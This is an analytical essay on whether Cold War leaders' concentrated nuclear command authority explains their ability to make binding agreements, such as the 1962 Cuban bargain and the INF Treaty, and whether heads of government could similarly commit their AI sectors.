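# Concentrated nuclear command authority and leaders' ability to commit their states: could heads of government commit their AI sectors in the same way?

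## The claim and the terms it depends on

Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making*, found that a single person appears to hold the power to order the use of nuclear weapons in practically every state that has them, though secrecy leaves many details uncertain. During the Cold War, the leaders of the United States and the Soviet Union settled several nuclear disputes with each other, one of them within days. A common explanation is that they could make promises on behalf of their states because they personally controlled the weapons. Heads of government appear to lack such control over artificial intelligence. Private companies build most of the leading systems, several agencies have some say over them, and a head of government who promised restraint might find that nobody had to obey.

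Set out step by step, the claim is this:

1. On each side of the Cold War one person held release authority, the power to order the use of nuclear weapons or to withhold that order.
2. Each leader could therefore deliver what he promised.
3. The two sides therefore reached agreements quickly.
4. Decisions to train, release and withdraw AI systems lie with many companies and agencies.
5. Heads of government therefore cannot commit their AI sectors in the same way.

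The statement about AI has wide support. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works consistently point to differences that limit the comparison, including that private industry dominates AI, whereas states controlled nuclear technology from early on. Hatz does not dismiss the comparison, because learning that a nuclear method would fail for AI is also a lesson.

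The inference marked by "therefore" has two problems. A leader can control the firing of a weapon without controlling everything they might promise to do with it. And even if personal control helped these particular leaders, that would not mean leaders without it must fail.

### The four leaders and their agreements

In October 1962, US president John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev, who led both the Soviet Communist Party and the government, ended the Cuban missile crisis with a bargain. The Soviet Union would remove its missiles from Cuba, the United States would not invade the island, and Kennedy secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey. The State Department's *The Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962* describes how the White House and the Kremlin handled the crisis with relatively little input from their bureaucracies, which is the best single piece of evidence for the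 claim. In August 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water.

Ronald Reagan was US president from 1981 to 1989. Mikhail Gorbachev became General Secretary of the Soviet Communist Party in 1985 and dealt with Reagan as party leader, not as premier. In December 1987 they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, under which both sides gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres.

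The word "quickly" describes the 1962 bargain much better than it does this treaty, which was signed six years after talks on intermediate-range missiles opened in 1981.

### Refusing to fire a missile and promising to scrap it

A leader who has promised not to fire a missile keeps the promise by doing nothing, and he needs no one's help as long as nobody else can launch it. If he has promised to scrap the missile, a crew has to remove the warhead, a transport unit has to move the missile, a plant has to cut it up, and somebody has to pay for the work. The other side will want to see it happen, and the next leader must not order a replacement.

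That second promise draws on command authority, the wider power to direct the forces that hold the weapons, including where they are based and whether they are withdrawn. The agreements of 1962, 1963 and 1987 covered where missiles were based, which tests a state could run and which missiles it could own, and none of them was a promise not to fire. Release authority made these leaders the people to talk to, but it was not the power that let them remove missiles.

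American law shows that such powers can be separate. Wellerstein points out that the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 let the president transfer weapons from civilian to military custody but did not specify who could order their use. President Truman transferred some weapons to the armed forces but never gave them the authority to use one. The opening premise that one leader controls nuclear use may not fully hold for the Soviet Union, because the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, could apparently act as a body to empower a military commander.

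### What it takes to commit a state

A commitment, in the sense that matters here, is a promise about a state's future conduct that the other side has reason to expect will be kept. Sincerity is not enough. A leader who wants to commit a state needs five things:

- Control of the thing promised. Khrushchev could offer to take the missiles out of Cuba because Soviet troops, not Cuban ones, held them.
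- Knowledge of what the state is doing. A president who promises that no company will train an AI model above a certain size has to know which companies are training one.
- Consent of those who can block. A US president may sign a treaty, but if all 100 senators vote, 34 of them can stop it.
- Legal force. A treaty limiting AI training would bind the governments that joined it, while a company would usually owe nothing until implementing legislation, a domestic law passed for the purpose, applied the limit to private firms.
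- Durability beyond the leader's term. Within two years of the October 1962 bargain Kennedy was dead and Khrushchev out of office, and the promise not to invade Cuba had to hold without them.

Release authority gives a leader control, but only over a single act. Whether the leader also had the other four is a separate question in every case, nuclear or not.

### Why anyone believes a promise

The standard account of credible promises goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling. His *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) imagines a buyer who wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. If he announces that $16,000 is his limit, the seller won't believe him, because the seller knows he would pay more. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying the house at $17,000 would then cost him $22,000,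 more than it is worth to him. Once the seller has seen the bet, he can only sell for $16,000 or not sell. The buyer gains by giving up his freedom to pay more, in a way that he cannot undo and the seller can see.

Promises follow the same logic, except that a promise is made to the other party in the bargain, while the buyer's bet was with an outsider. Schelling's example is a corporation's legal "right" to be sued. Nobody wants to be sued, but a firm that could not be sued would find it hard to borrow money. He also described the problem as a game in which both players prefer joint restraint to what each can secure alone, but each does better still by cheating while the other holds back. If they move in turn, an enforceable promise from the second player is enough, but if they move at the same time, both must be able to bind themselves.

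No court can make a great power pay damages for breaking an arms agreement, so states look for substitutes for legal enforcement. Schelling suggested that two countries that want to keep an island out of military use may have to make it useless. Scrapping a missile instead of promising not to fire it likewise removes the option. When nobody can observe compliance directly, the parties have to base the agreement on something they can observe, even if it is not quite what they care about. They can also split a large exchange into small ones. Two people who each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does may both hold back, but if they take turns giving small instalments, neither ever risks more than one instalment.

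The political scientist James Fearon applied these ideas to war. In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), he argued that two states can fail to agree on terms both prefer to fighting because they cannot credibly promise to keep to them. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), he distinguished two ways a leader can show that he means what he says. He can tie his hands, so that he will be punished later if he breaks his word, chiefly by his public or his colleagues ("audience costs"). Or he can sink costs by spending money now, for instance on mobilising troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either method, and on average they do better by tying their hands, although this raises the risk of war. The distinction matters because money already spent shows how much a leader cares now but does not punish him for changing course later. According to Martin (2010), in *International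 Institutions*, scholars had often confused the two methods before Fearon.

Reiter (2025) argues in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* that states rarely tie their hands. He finds that every alliance treaty since 1945 is worded loosely enough to let a member stay out of a war without breaking the treaty. He studies promises to fight, where being bound to the wrong war could be ruinous, and he expects leaders to accept tighter commitments where flexibility is less valuable. A promise to disarm carries a different danger, that the other side will cheat. Still, it is worth checking whether a leader's promise about AI is worded just as loosely.

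Schelling held that a leader can stake his reputation only on a promise that others know about, but Kennedy's promise about Turkey was secret. In *Tying Hands Behind Closed Doors*, Yarhi-Milo (2013) argues that an adversary can trust a secret concession from a leader with strong opponents at home because the adversary could expose it. She tested the idea on Richard Nixon's private assurances to China in 1972 and on the secret talks between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization that led to the Oslo accord of 1993. She did not test it on the 1962 crisis, but the mechanism fits Kennedy's promise. *Autocratic Audience Costs* argues that leaders outside democracies also face audience costs, because elites can punish a leader who backs down.

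Concentrated power gives a leader more control over carrying out a promise but may well make the promise less durable, which weakens the claim in one respect. A leader who can carry out a promise without anyone's consent can also withdraw it that way. Schelling observed that US negotiators with a free hand may be unable to make any position stick, while negotiators whom Congress has constrained by law hold a position the other side can see is firm.

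### The table at home

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) examines whether a leader can keep a promise, which is a separate problem from whether he will. Putnam pictured each national leader as playing at two tables. Foreign counterparts sit at the first, and legislators, party figures, government agencies and interest groups sit at the second. A deal that pleases the people at one table may be unacceptable to those at the other. He used the term "win-set" for all the agreements that the people at home would accept in a simple yes-or-no vote. Two governments can agree only where their win-sets overlap. A small win-set makes failure more likely, but it can also help in bargaining. During the Panama Canal negotiations, for example, American officials warned the Panamanians that any treaty would have to satisfy 67 senators.

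Putnam uses "ratification" to mean any domestic decision that an agreement needs to take effect, not only a state's formal acceptance of a signed treaty. In this sense, trade unions that refuse to cooperate with an austerity programme have rejected it. The idea also applies outside democracies. In 1930, for example, the Japanese military had a special role in deciding on the London Naval Treaty. A Soviet or Chinese leader also needs acceptance at home, even if outsiders cannot see who has to give it.

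When a leader breaks a promise because the people at home will not go along, Putnam calls it involuntary defection, as opposed to cheating by choice. One of his examples comes close to the AI case because it involved goods that belonged to private firms. Prime Minister Sato of Japan made President Nixon a promise in a dispute over textile exports and could not deliver it.

But in Putnam's main case, leaders made commitments and acted on them without commanding their economies as a president commands missiles. At a summit in Bonn in 1978, Chancellor Helmut Schmidt of West Germany agreed to a fiscal stimulus of 1 percent of national output, Prime Minister Takeo Fukuda of Japan pledged new efforts to reach 7 percent growth, and President Jimmy Carter pledged to lift controls on domestic oil prices by the end of 1980. Congress had blocked decontrol under Nixon and Ford and kept blocking it under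 Carter, yet Germany and Japan acted more than six months before he did. In April 1979 Carter chose gradual decontrol by administrative action, which brought American oil prices up to world levels by October 1981, later than he had pledged.

The three governments carried out almost all of the package. Putnam argues that a powerful minority inside each government already wanted what the other governments were asking for, and that the summit gave it enough influence to win. So a leader whose powers are scattered can commit a state without personal control, if he promises only what he has some means to deliver and has strong allies at home. One summit on economic policy cannot show how often this works, or that it would work for a technology that rivals regard as a military advantage.

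### Three senses of "binding"

People use "binding" to mean different things when they describe an agreement. The parties may be legally obliged to keep it, as they were with the INF Treaty once both states had ratified it in 1988. Breaking it may be politically damaging. Carter's aides, on both sides of the argument over oil prices, treated the Bonn pledge as something he could not ignore, and Putnam attributes this to the political and diplomatic damage that reneging would have done. Or the parties may have physically carried out the agreement, so that breaking it would mean rebuilding or replacing what is gone.

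Being bound to keep a promise is different from being able to keep it. No legislature voted on Kennedy's promise to remove missiles from Turkey, and the public could not hold him to it because it was secret. The missiles still left, in April 1963 according to *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, a timeline from Global Zero, a group that campaigns against nuclear weapons. With AI, a government can be bound by a promise it is unable to keep. Suppose it promised by treaty to withdraw an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its numerical parameters. The government would have a legal duty and would be embarrassed to fail, but anyone with enough computing power could go on running a copy, and no order from a head of government would bring the copies back.

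## How the power to release nuclear weapons was concentrated

When the first atomic bombs fell on Japan, the US president did not have sole authority to release them. The Quebec Agreement of 1943 barred the United States from using the bomb against another country without Britain's consent, and Secretary of War Henry Stimson formally approved the strike plan. President Harry Truman orally assented to preparations already under way. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, later called the president's decision "one of noninterference".

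*Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, an online history from The President and the Bomb, dates presidential control over the use of nuclear weapons to 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki. General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, had reported that another bomb could be dropped in about a week. General George Marshall, the Army chief of staff, replied that nobody was to release it over Japan "without express authority from the President". Truman told his cabinet the same day that he had ordered the atomic bombing stopped because the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible.

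### Custody first, doctrine later

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 left open who could order the use of nuclear weapons. For a few years, custody limited military use in place of a rule, because a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, held the weapons. Truman turned down most military requests for them and never let the military have more than nine complete weapons, which went to Guam from 1951.

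In May 1948 Kenneth Royall, the Secretary of the Army, pointed out that nobody had settled who could authorise an atomic attack, which left open the possibility that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, could do so on their own initiative. The State Department answered that the question had never officially come before it. That September the National Security Council, the president's committee on foreign and defence policy, adopted *United States Policy on Atomic Warfare* (NSC-30), which left the decision to the president "when he considers such decision to be required".

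The reasoning in NSC-30 is hard to reconcile with the idea that concentrated authority exists to make promises possible. The council wanted to keep the country free to use the bomb, so it advised against any commitment to give up that freedom before an effective system of international control was in place. As part of the same policy, it gave one person the decision to use the bomb.

Two years later the White House told the press that "by law" only the president could authorise use of the bomb, though no such law existed. In 1952 Truman approved a procedure under which the president would authorise the Secretary of Defense to use atomic weapons, which gave the secretary a place in the chain of command but no veto.

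### Eisenhower's advance permission

Civilian custody did not last. Newer weapons came sealed, with the nuclear core already inside, and fear of a surprise attack made it seem dangerous to keep them away from the forces that would use them. When President Dwight Eisenhower left office in January 1961, the military held about 90 percent of the United States' more than 18,000 nuclear weapons.

Eisenhower also loosened release authority through pre-delegation, which gave subordinates advance permission to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances. Burr (2001) describes its growth in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*. In the mid-1950s Eisenhower approved the use of nuclear weapons to defend American territory against air attack. In May 1957 he signed a broader authorisation, and officials spent the next three years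 turning it into instructions for the heads of Strategic Air Command, the European and Atlantic commands and a few others. If one of them could not reach the president in time, he could use nuclear weapons against certain kinds of major attack, including a missile launched at the United States from a submarine and a major assault on large American forces abroad. The attack did not have to be nuclear, so if Soviet-bloc armies had overrun American troops in West Germany with tanks and artillery, the commander in Europe could have started a nuclear war on his own judgement.

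Eisenhower knew the risk and went over the drafts himself. In June 1958 he objected that giving such authority to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out". Only six or seven top commanders were to read the instructions, and each had to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. The authority lapsed as soon as a commander could reach the president or a successor.

Pre-delegation left the president's legal authority unchanged, because the permission came from him. But it meant that nuclear war could begin without the president making a decision that day. General Andrew Goodpaster, a White House aide, showed John F. Kennedy the pre-delegation papers the day before Kennedy's inauguration. Kennedy and his successor Lyndon Johnson apparently kept the instructions in force, according to documents described in the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files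 Show*.

### Kennedy's locks, and the briefcase

After a year of holding sole authority to use nuclear weapons, Kennedy was still unsure how to exercise it. In January 1962, with a possible war over Berlin on his mind, he wanted to know whether he could order a strike without consulting the Joint Chiefs or the defence secretary, what he should say to the war room, and how the officer who answered would know it was him. These questions appear in documents that accompany the National Security Archive's *Bill Clinton-Boris Yeltsin Discussions of the Nuclear Football* (2018).

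The other worry was that somebody else might fire the weapons. American weapons sat at bases across Europe, some of them meant for allied aircraft and missiles. In June 1962 Kennedy decided to fit coded locks, later called permissive action links, to all the weapons in NATO commands, for both American and allied forces. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) records the decision, with a technical review attached by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. For aircraft bombs and longer-range missiles, Wiesner described an electromechanical lock that would leave the weapon inoperable until it received a preset number. Some older bombs would get a plain combination lock over the socket for the arming plug.

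Wiesner listed four things a lock might do: stop a single psychotic individual, meet the legal and political requirements of American control, prevent unauthorised use by troops under the strain of a crisis or battle, or make a stolen weapon useless. He thought the available equipment would work well against a psychotic individual and deter unauthorised use by troops, but it could not fully deal with theft. He also noted that any level of command could hold the code, down to the American officer guarding the weapon. A lock would add little to the president's control if the local custodian held the code, so its effect depended on who held the code as much as on the hardware.

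Wiesner expected installation of the locks to finish in August 1964, so the weapons in Europe went through the Cuban crisis largely without them. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) records that in August 1963 officials were still putting off a decision on locks for the Minuteman intercontinental missiles in the United States.

*Presidents and the 'Nuclear Football'* (Burr, 2025) dates the "football", the briefcase that follows the president, to Eisenhower's time, when aides carried a satchel of emergency proclamations and nuclear authorisation papers. A handbook of attack options was added in 1963. By Jimmy Carter's presidency, if not before, the president also carried a card of codes to prove his identity to the Pentagon. These are separate from the codes for a permissive action link, which make the weapon work.

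### How little of this was law

Congress had legislated on custody, ownership and the transfer of weapons to the armed forces. Everything else came from the executive: Truman's order of August 1945, NSC-30, the 1952 procedure, pre-delegation, the decision to fit locks, and the contents of the briefcase. Much of it was secret. The public learned of pre-delegation only in the early 1980s, and the government released a redacted text of Eisenhower's instructions in 2001. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* concludes that sole authority rests largely on policy tradition, although officials often cite the president's constitutional role as commander in chief. In November 1962, Kennedy said he could see no logical reason why the president should have the decision, but "history had given him this power".

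Congress kept its power over which nuclear weapons the country buys and how many, which Singh (2018), in *Unchecked and Unbalanced?*, considers undoubted. Singh considers its power to tell a president how to use existing weapons much more doubtful. Kennedy could have ordered a nuclear strike without asking Congress, but he needed a supplementary appropriation from it to put locks on the bombs.

### The Soviet chain of command

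Soviet leaders kept control mainly by keeping warheads away from the troops. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, describes how the weapons industry stored and assembled the early bombs. Releasing them to the military apparently required a joint decision by political and military leaders. In 1958 a special branch of the defence ministry, the 12th Main Directorate, took over. Its units guarded the warheads in separate depots and would have fitted them to missiles or loaded them onto aircraft only on orders. Early missiles stood on duty without warheads, and Soviet bombers did not fly patrols with nuclear weapons aboard.

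Ships were the exception. When a nuclear torpedo or missile went aboard, custody passed to the crew.

The General Staff, the military's central planning and command body, sent orders by ordinary cable and radio, with codes for the receiving unit to check against its own copy. The weapons had no equivalent of the American locks until much later. From the second half of the 1960s, missiles in silos carried their warheads permanently, so separate storage no longer protected the most important part of the force, and engineers began to design a more elaborate command system.

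In Podvig's account of the mature system, the General Staff's duty officer would respond to a warning of attack by setting up a conference call that probably included the General Secretary of the Communist Party, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they would send a "preliminary command", which connected the launch circuits without launching anything. They would then normally wait for proof of an attack, such as nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, before giving the launch order. Khrushchev had nothing like the Cheget, the leader's portable terminal for this. It entered service in 1983 according to the blog Russian Defense Policy, and Konstantin Chernenko, who led the party in 1984 and 1985, was the first leader to have it with him.

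Podvig judges that the General Secretary "almost certainly" could not order a launch alone. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* describes one safeguard, under which the system would accept a launch order only after a "missile attack" signal. To strike first, the leader and the defence minister would both have had to order the central command post to create that signal by hand.

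The leader's terminal also depended on people he did not fully control. During the attempted coup of August 1991, plotters cut off Mikhail Gorbachev's communications at his Crimean holiday residence, and the next day the General Staff flew his terminal and its operators back to Moscow. Tsypkin (2004), in *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"*, translates the testimony of the officers involved. The colonel in charge of the president's link said the whole system could not work without the president's terminal, but a senior official responsible for the arms industry said the General Staff could still have launched a retaliatory strike.

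That disagreement is typical of the Soviet evidence, which comes largely from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories, whereas the American record includes the orders themselves. Accounts of even basic points have changed. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project describes launching on warning, before enemy warheads land, as a main option in Soviet doctrine, but Podvig argued in a 2025 paper that Soviet planners had rejected it as their primary option. It is fairly safe to say that control was highly centralized, but doubtful that it ever rested with one person, as it does in the United States.

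### Where control leaked in October 1962

General Issa Pliyev, who commanded the Soviet forces in Cuba, had medium-range missiles that could reach American cities and nearly a hundred smaller nuclear warheads for short-range rockets, coastal cruise missiles and bombers. The smaller warheads could have destroyed an invasion force. General Anatoly Gribkov, who helped plan the deployment, said in 1992 that Khrushchev had told Pliyev in July 1962 that he could use the short-range rockets against an American landing if he lost contact with Moscow. The only evidence for this conversation is testimony. In September 1962 the General Staff drafted a similar written order, but the defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, never signed it.

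Moscow tightened the rules once the crisis began. On 22 October, shortly before Kennedy announced on television that he knew about the missiles, the Presidium (the name the Politburo then used) considered wording that could have let Pliyev use nuclear weapons, but decided against it. Moscow instead ordered him by telegram to repel an attack with all his forces except the missiles and the nuclear warheads. On 27 October Malinovsky prohibited him from using any nuclear weapon without orders from Moscow, naming each of the short-range systems. Pliyev obeyed. The warheads had no coded locks, so Khrushchev's control over them depended on a radio link, the officers guarding the depots and Pliyev's willingness to follow orders.

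Events the same day showed the limits of that willingness when the weapon was conventional. An American U-2 spy plane crossed eastern Cuba, and two of Pliyev's subordinates, Generals Stepan Grechko and Leonid Garbuz, tried to reach him for permission to fire. When they failed, they decided to fire anyway, and the missile killed the pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Kennedy's advisers suspected that the Kremlin had deliberately escalated the crisis, but Khrushchev had not ordered the attack. Kennedy held back from the retaliatory strike they had planned for such a case.

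At about the same time, Captain Charles Maultsby flew another American U-2 into Soviet airspace over eastern Siberia, which Kennedy had not intended. Maultsby had taken off from Alaska to collect debris near the North Pole from Soviet nuclear tests, and he lost his way because the northern lights obscured the stars he was navigating by. Soviet fighters went up to intercept him, and American fighters took off from Alaska to escort him home. Because of the crisis alert, the American fighters carried air-to-air missiles with nuclear warheads. Kennedy's locks were meant for weapons in NATO commands, so little beyond training and discipline stopped a pilot from firing one of these missiles. Khrushchev complained to Kennedy the next day that Soviet forces could have taken the U-2 for a bomber.

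The case of the submarine B-59 is harder to judge. It was one of four Soviet submarines sent towards Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo. On 27 October American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to signal it to surface, but the officers on board did not recognise the signal. Vadim Orlov, a signals intelligence officer on B-59, later recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, believed war might have started and ordered the nuclear torpedo made ready. In Orlov's account, Savitsky calmed down after talking to the political officer and to Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine group's chief of staff, who happened to be aboard. Other veterans of the mission have doubted that Savitsky came so close. Arkhipov himself placed the dangerous moment later, when the submarine had surfaced and American aircraft were flying low overhead. The witnesses' accounts do not support the popular story that three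 officers voted and Arkhipov cast the deciding "no". Whether or not Orlov's memory is accurate, the crew had custody of a nuclear weapon with no coded lock and could not readily talk to Moscow.

### What release authority could promise

Release authority is best suited to promises of restraint, but even these were less secure in 1962 than the claim supposes. Both leaders had the right to forbid nuclear use, but they could not physically prevent it everywhere, and some American commanders already had permission to use nuclear weapons without asking. Restraint held partly because both leaders wanted it and ordered it, and partly because officers far from either capital were cautious or lucky. Later locks and communications systems made such promises more secure.

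History also supports the distinction between the authority to release nuclear weapons and the wider powers needed to withdraw or destroy them and to limit tests. Truman controlled nuclear use as tightly as any president, with the bombs physically out of the military's reach, but he reached no nuclear agreement with the Soviet Union. Gorbachev probably could not have ordered a launch by himself, yet he signed the INF Treaty, and the Soviet Union carried it out. Two cases cannot settle the matter, since Truman and Gorbachev faced very different partners, but they are the opposite of what we would expect if sole launch authority were what enabled a leader to keep commitments.

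We can still ask whether each kind of promise depended on the power to order a launch or on command of the armed forces, though one could object that the distinction is artificial because the same person held both powers. That overlap is probably why the explanation sounds so convincing.

To withdraw missiles, a leader needs a chain of command. If a Soviet general in Cuba had refused to load the missiles onto ships, Khrushchev could have replaced him with one who would. Kennedy's position was weaker in Turkey, where he controlled the warheads of the American-made missiles but had to deal with an ally before he could remove the missiles. To limit testing, a leader needs authority over laboratories and test sites. Eisenhower suspended American tests in 1958 by directing the government agency that ran them, which did not depend on his power to launch a strike.

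The power to destroy weapons depends most on ownership, because a government can cut up its own missile without first having to buy it or win a lawsuit. American law was firmer on ownership than on release authority. A paper in Foreign Relations of the United States (1952) records that the 1946 Act gave the Atomic Energy Commission ownership of all fissionable materials, which are used to make bombs. In the Soviet Union, the state owned the entire industry. These powers also had limits, since Congress controlled the money and the military's opinion carried weight when a treaty needed consent, as a later section describes.

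Private industry had a large part in building the American arsenal. Martin Marietta, for example, built the Pershing II missiles that the United States gave up under the 1987 treaty. But the Army owned the missiles by then and soldiers operated them, so the government did not need the manufacturer's permission to destroy them. By contrast, a company that trains an AI model usually still owns it after it goes into use, and its engineers are not under military orders.

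## How the October 1962 bargain was made and carried out

Kennedy and Khrushchev settled the terms of the Cuban bargain between 26 and 28 October 1962. Carrying it out took until late April 1963, and Khrushchev had publicly accepted one term that he never managed to deliver. Each leader easily kept the promises that only his own forces had to carry out, but the other promises depended on Cuba, Turkey and Italy.

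### Three days of messages

On 26 October Khrushchev sent Kennedy a loosely worded proposal. Soviet ships would carry no weapons to Cuba, the United States would declare that it would not invade the island or support anyone who did, and the need for Soviet "military specialists" there would then disappear. The next day, in a message that Moscow broadcast, he explicitly offered to remove the weapons, but he also demanded that the United States take its "analogous means" out of Turkey. He proposed that both sides finish within a month. The State Department later published these passages with a memorandum to President Nixon.

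The "analogous means" were Jupiters, American-made intermediate-range ballistic missiles. A squadron of 15 had become operational at Çiğli air base in March 1962, according to the National Security Archive.

Kennedy answered the first message in public and the second in private. His public answer, the *Telegram of President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev's Letter of October 26* (1962), went out at 8:05 p.m. on 27 October, and the White House gave the text to the press. In it he made no mention of Turkey and spelled out terms that Khrushchev had only hinted at. The Soviet Union would remove the weapons under United Nations observation and send no more. Once UN arrangements were in place, the United States would lift its "quarantine", the naval blockade of weapons bound for Cuba, and give assurances against an invasion.

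President Kennedy sent his private answer through his brother Robert, the Attorney General, who met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that evening. According to Dobrynin's cable to Moscow, which appears in a National Security Archive collection, Robert Kennedy said that if the missiles in Turkey were the only obstacle, the president saw no insurmountable difficulty. But the president could say nothing about it in public, because the NATO Council had formally approved the missiles and a unilateral withdrawal would split the alliance. Robert Kennedy said the removal would take four to five months. He wanted an answer the next day, but called this a request, not an ultimatum.

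Nine American officials knew of this offer, as Burr and Nuti recount in *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis*. They were John and Robert Kennedy, Secretary of State Dean Rusk, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, their deputies George Ball and Roswell Gilpatric, national security adviser McGeorge Bundy, Soviet specialist Llewellyn Thompson and speechwriter Theodore Sorensen. Neither Vice President Lyndon Johnson nor any general was among them. Bundy later recalled that Robert Kennedy was to warn Dobrynin that any Soviet mention of the assurance would make it "null and void".

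Khrushchev accepted on 28 October. To save time, he had his letter read on Moscow Radio, at 5 p.m. Moscow time according to the JFK Library's *Uneasy Peace*. He had ordered his officers to dismantle the weapons, crate them and ship them home, and he was prepared to let UN representatives verify the dismantling. Kennedy replied that afternoon and said he had not waited for the official text (*Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev*, 1962).

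### The letter that Robert Kennedy gave back

Khrushchev wrote a second letter that day, which he did not broadcast. In the *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (1962), he agreed to keep the Turkish question confidential, but wrote that his public proposals "took into account" Kennedy's agreement to resolve it. Dobrynin delivered the letter on 29 October. Robert Kennedy studied it overnight, then called Dobrynin in and asked him to take it back.

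Dobrynin (1962), in *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the US Dobrynin*, reported to Moscow that Robert Kennedy had confirmed an "understanding" on the missiles in Turkey but would not exchange even the most confidential letters about it. Kennedy explained that such a letter might surface one day and do irreparable harm to his political career. The only guarantee he could offer was his word, along with the precedent of the president's oral promise to Khrushchev to withdraw some American troops from Thailand, which the president had kept. He said that only Rusk and Thompson knew of the understanding besides the president, though five others did too. Dobrynin took the letter back because he thought that refusing would only weaken Kennedy's assurance.

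The two governments never exchanged letters on Turkey, but records of the promise survived. Dobrynin's cables stayed in the Soviet archives, and Soviet officials released the returned letter about thirty years later. Robert Kennedy had also described the deal explicitly in his diary, but Sorensen cut the passage when he edited the diary for publication after Robert Kennedy's assassination. Sorensen admitted this only in January 1989.

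Until then, Rusk and Bundy had insisted that Robert Kennedy gave Dobrynin an informal assurance and not a promise. The cables make that hard to believe. On 30 October Dobrynin asked again whether the president confirmed the understanding, and Robert Kennedy again said he did. Garthoff (1995), in *Russian Foreign Ministry Documents On the Cuban Missile Crisis*, also concludes that this was an understanding and not merely a statement of American plans.

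It is less clear how many people knew in Moscow. Khrushchev and Dobrynin knew, and so apparently did Anastas Mikoyan, the deputy premier whom Khrushchev sent to Havana in November. Garthoff notes that Mikoyan did not tell Fidel Castro, Cuba's prime minister, who found the idea of such a trade repugnant.

By the end of October the two leaders had made these promises:

| Promise | How they made it | Whose cooperation it needed |
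|---|---|---|
| The Soviet Union removes "offensive" weapons from Cuba and sends no more | Public letters | Soviet forces |
| UN representatives verify the removal | Public letters | Cuba |
| The United States lifts the quarantine | Public letters | The US Navy |
| The United States gives assurances against an invasion of Cuba | Public letters, conditional on UN arrangements | Later presidents |
| The United States removes its missiles from Turkey in four to five months | Orally and in secret | Turkey and, in practice, Italy |
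| The Soviet Union keeps quiet about Turkey | Orally and in secret | The Soviet officials who knew |

### What left Cuba

Khrushchev's order was enough to move the missiles. On 20 November, he reported in his *Message From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* that all 42 were gone. American ships and aircraft had counted and photographed them at sea, and Kennedy confirmed the number in *President Kennedy's Statement on Cuba, November 20, 1962*.

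The Il-28 bombers caused more trouble, because the two leaders had never defined "offensive". Kennedy argued that the word covered these jets, which could carry nuclear bombs, and he pointed to his television address of 22 October and the quarantine proclamation that followed. Khrushchev replied that the letters of 27 and 28 October referred only to missiles, and that a unilateral American statement could not define what both sides had agreed. He had a reasonable case, but Kennedy kept the quarantine in place. On 20 November Khrushchev promised to remove the bombers within a month, and Kennedy lifted the quarantine the same day. On 11 December Khrushchev wrote that the planes had left ahead of schedule.

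The concession on the bombers damaged Khrushchev's standing with the Cubans, whom Mikoyan had only just assured that there would be no more concessions. The National Security Archive (2012) reports that Castro accepted the decision but refused to see Mikoyan for two days and ordered his forces to fire on low-flying American reconnaissance planes. When Mikoyan later argued that the bombers were outdated anyway, Castro asked why the Soviets had sent them to Cuba.

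General Pliyev also had smaller nuclear warheads, 98 by the National Security Archive's count (2013). The letters did not mention them, and American intelligence did not know they were in Cuba. In early November Moscow intended to leave them on the island, and on 9 November it approved Mikoyan's proposal to train Cubans and gradually hand over all the remaining weapons. Mikoyan changed his mind after Castro told Cuba's UN representative that "we possess tactical nuclear weapons, which we should keep". On 22 November, with Moscow's approval, Mikoyan told Castro that an unpublished Soviet law prohibited such transfers. He had most likely invented the law. The cargo ship *Arkhangelsk* sailed with all 98 warheads on 1 December.

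On 20 November Khrushchev told Kennedy that all nuclear weapons had already left Cuba, and Kennedy passed this on to the American public. In fact the last of them did not leave until 1 December, and Kennedy had no way to find this out. Khrushchev controlled his forces firmly enough to bring home weapons that nobody had asked him to remove, but he could also have left them in Cuba and still appeared to keep the bargain.

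### Castro refuses inspection

Castro learned from a radio broadcast that the Soviet Union was giving up the missiles. Two days later U Thant, the acting UN Secretary-General, arrived in Havana to ask for a ground inspection team and a reconnaissance plane during the dismantling, which would take about two weeks. The Militant's *'U.S. has no right to demand inspections'* (2002) prints a transcript of their talk. Castro refused the team, the plane and a suggestion that the Red Cross check ships in Cuban ports. He argued that Cuba had broken no law and that only a defeated country had to accept such conditions. He also asked why the Soviet pledge to withdraw the missiles needed inspectors when the American pledge not to invade needed no guarantee. U Thant conceded that the UN could act only with Cuba's consent.

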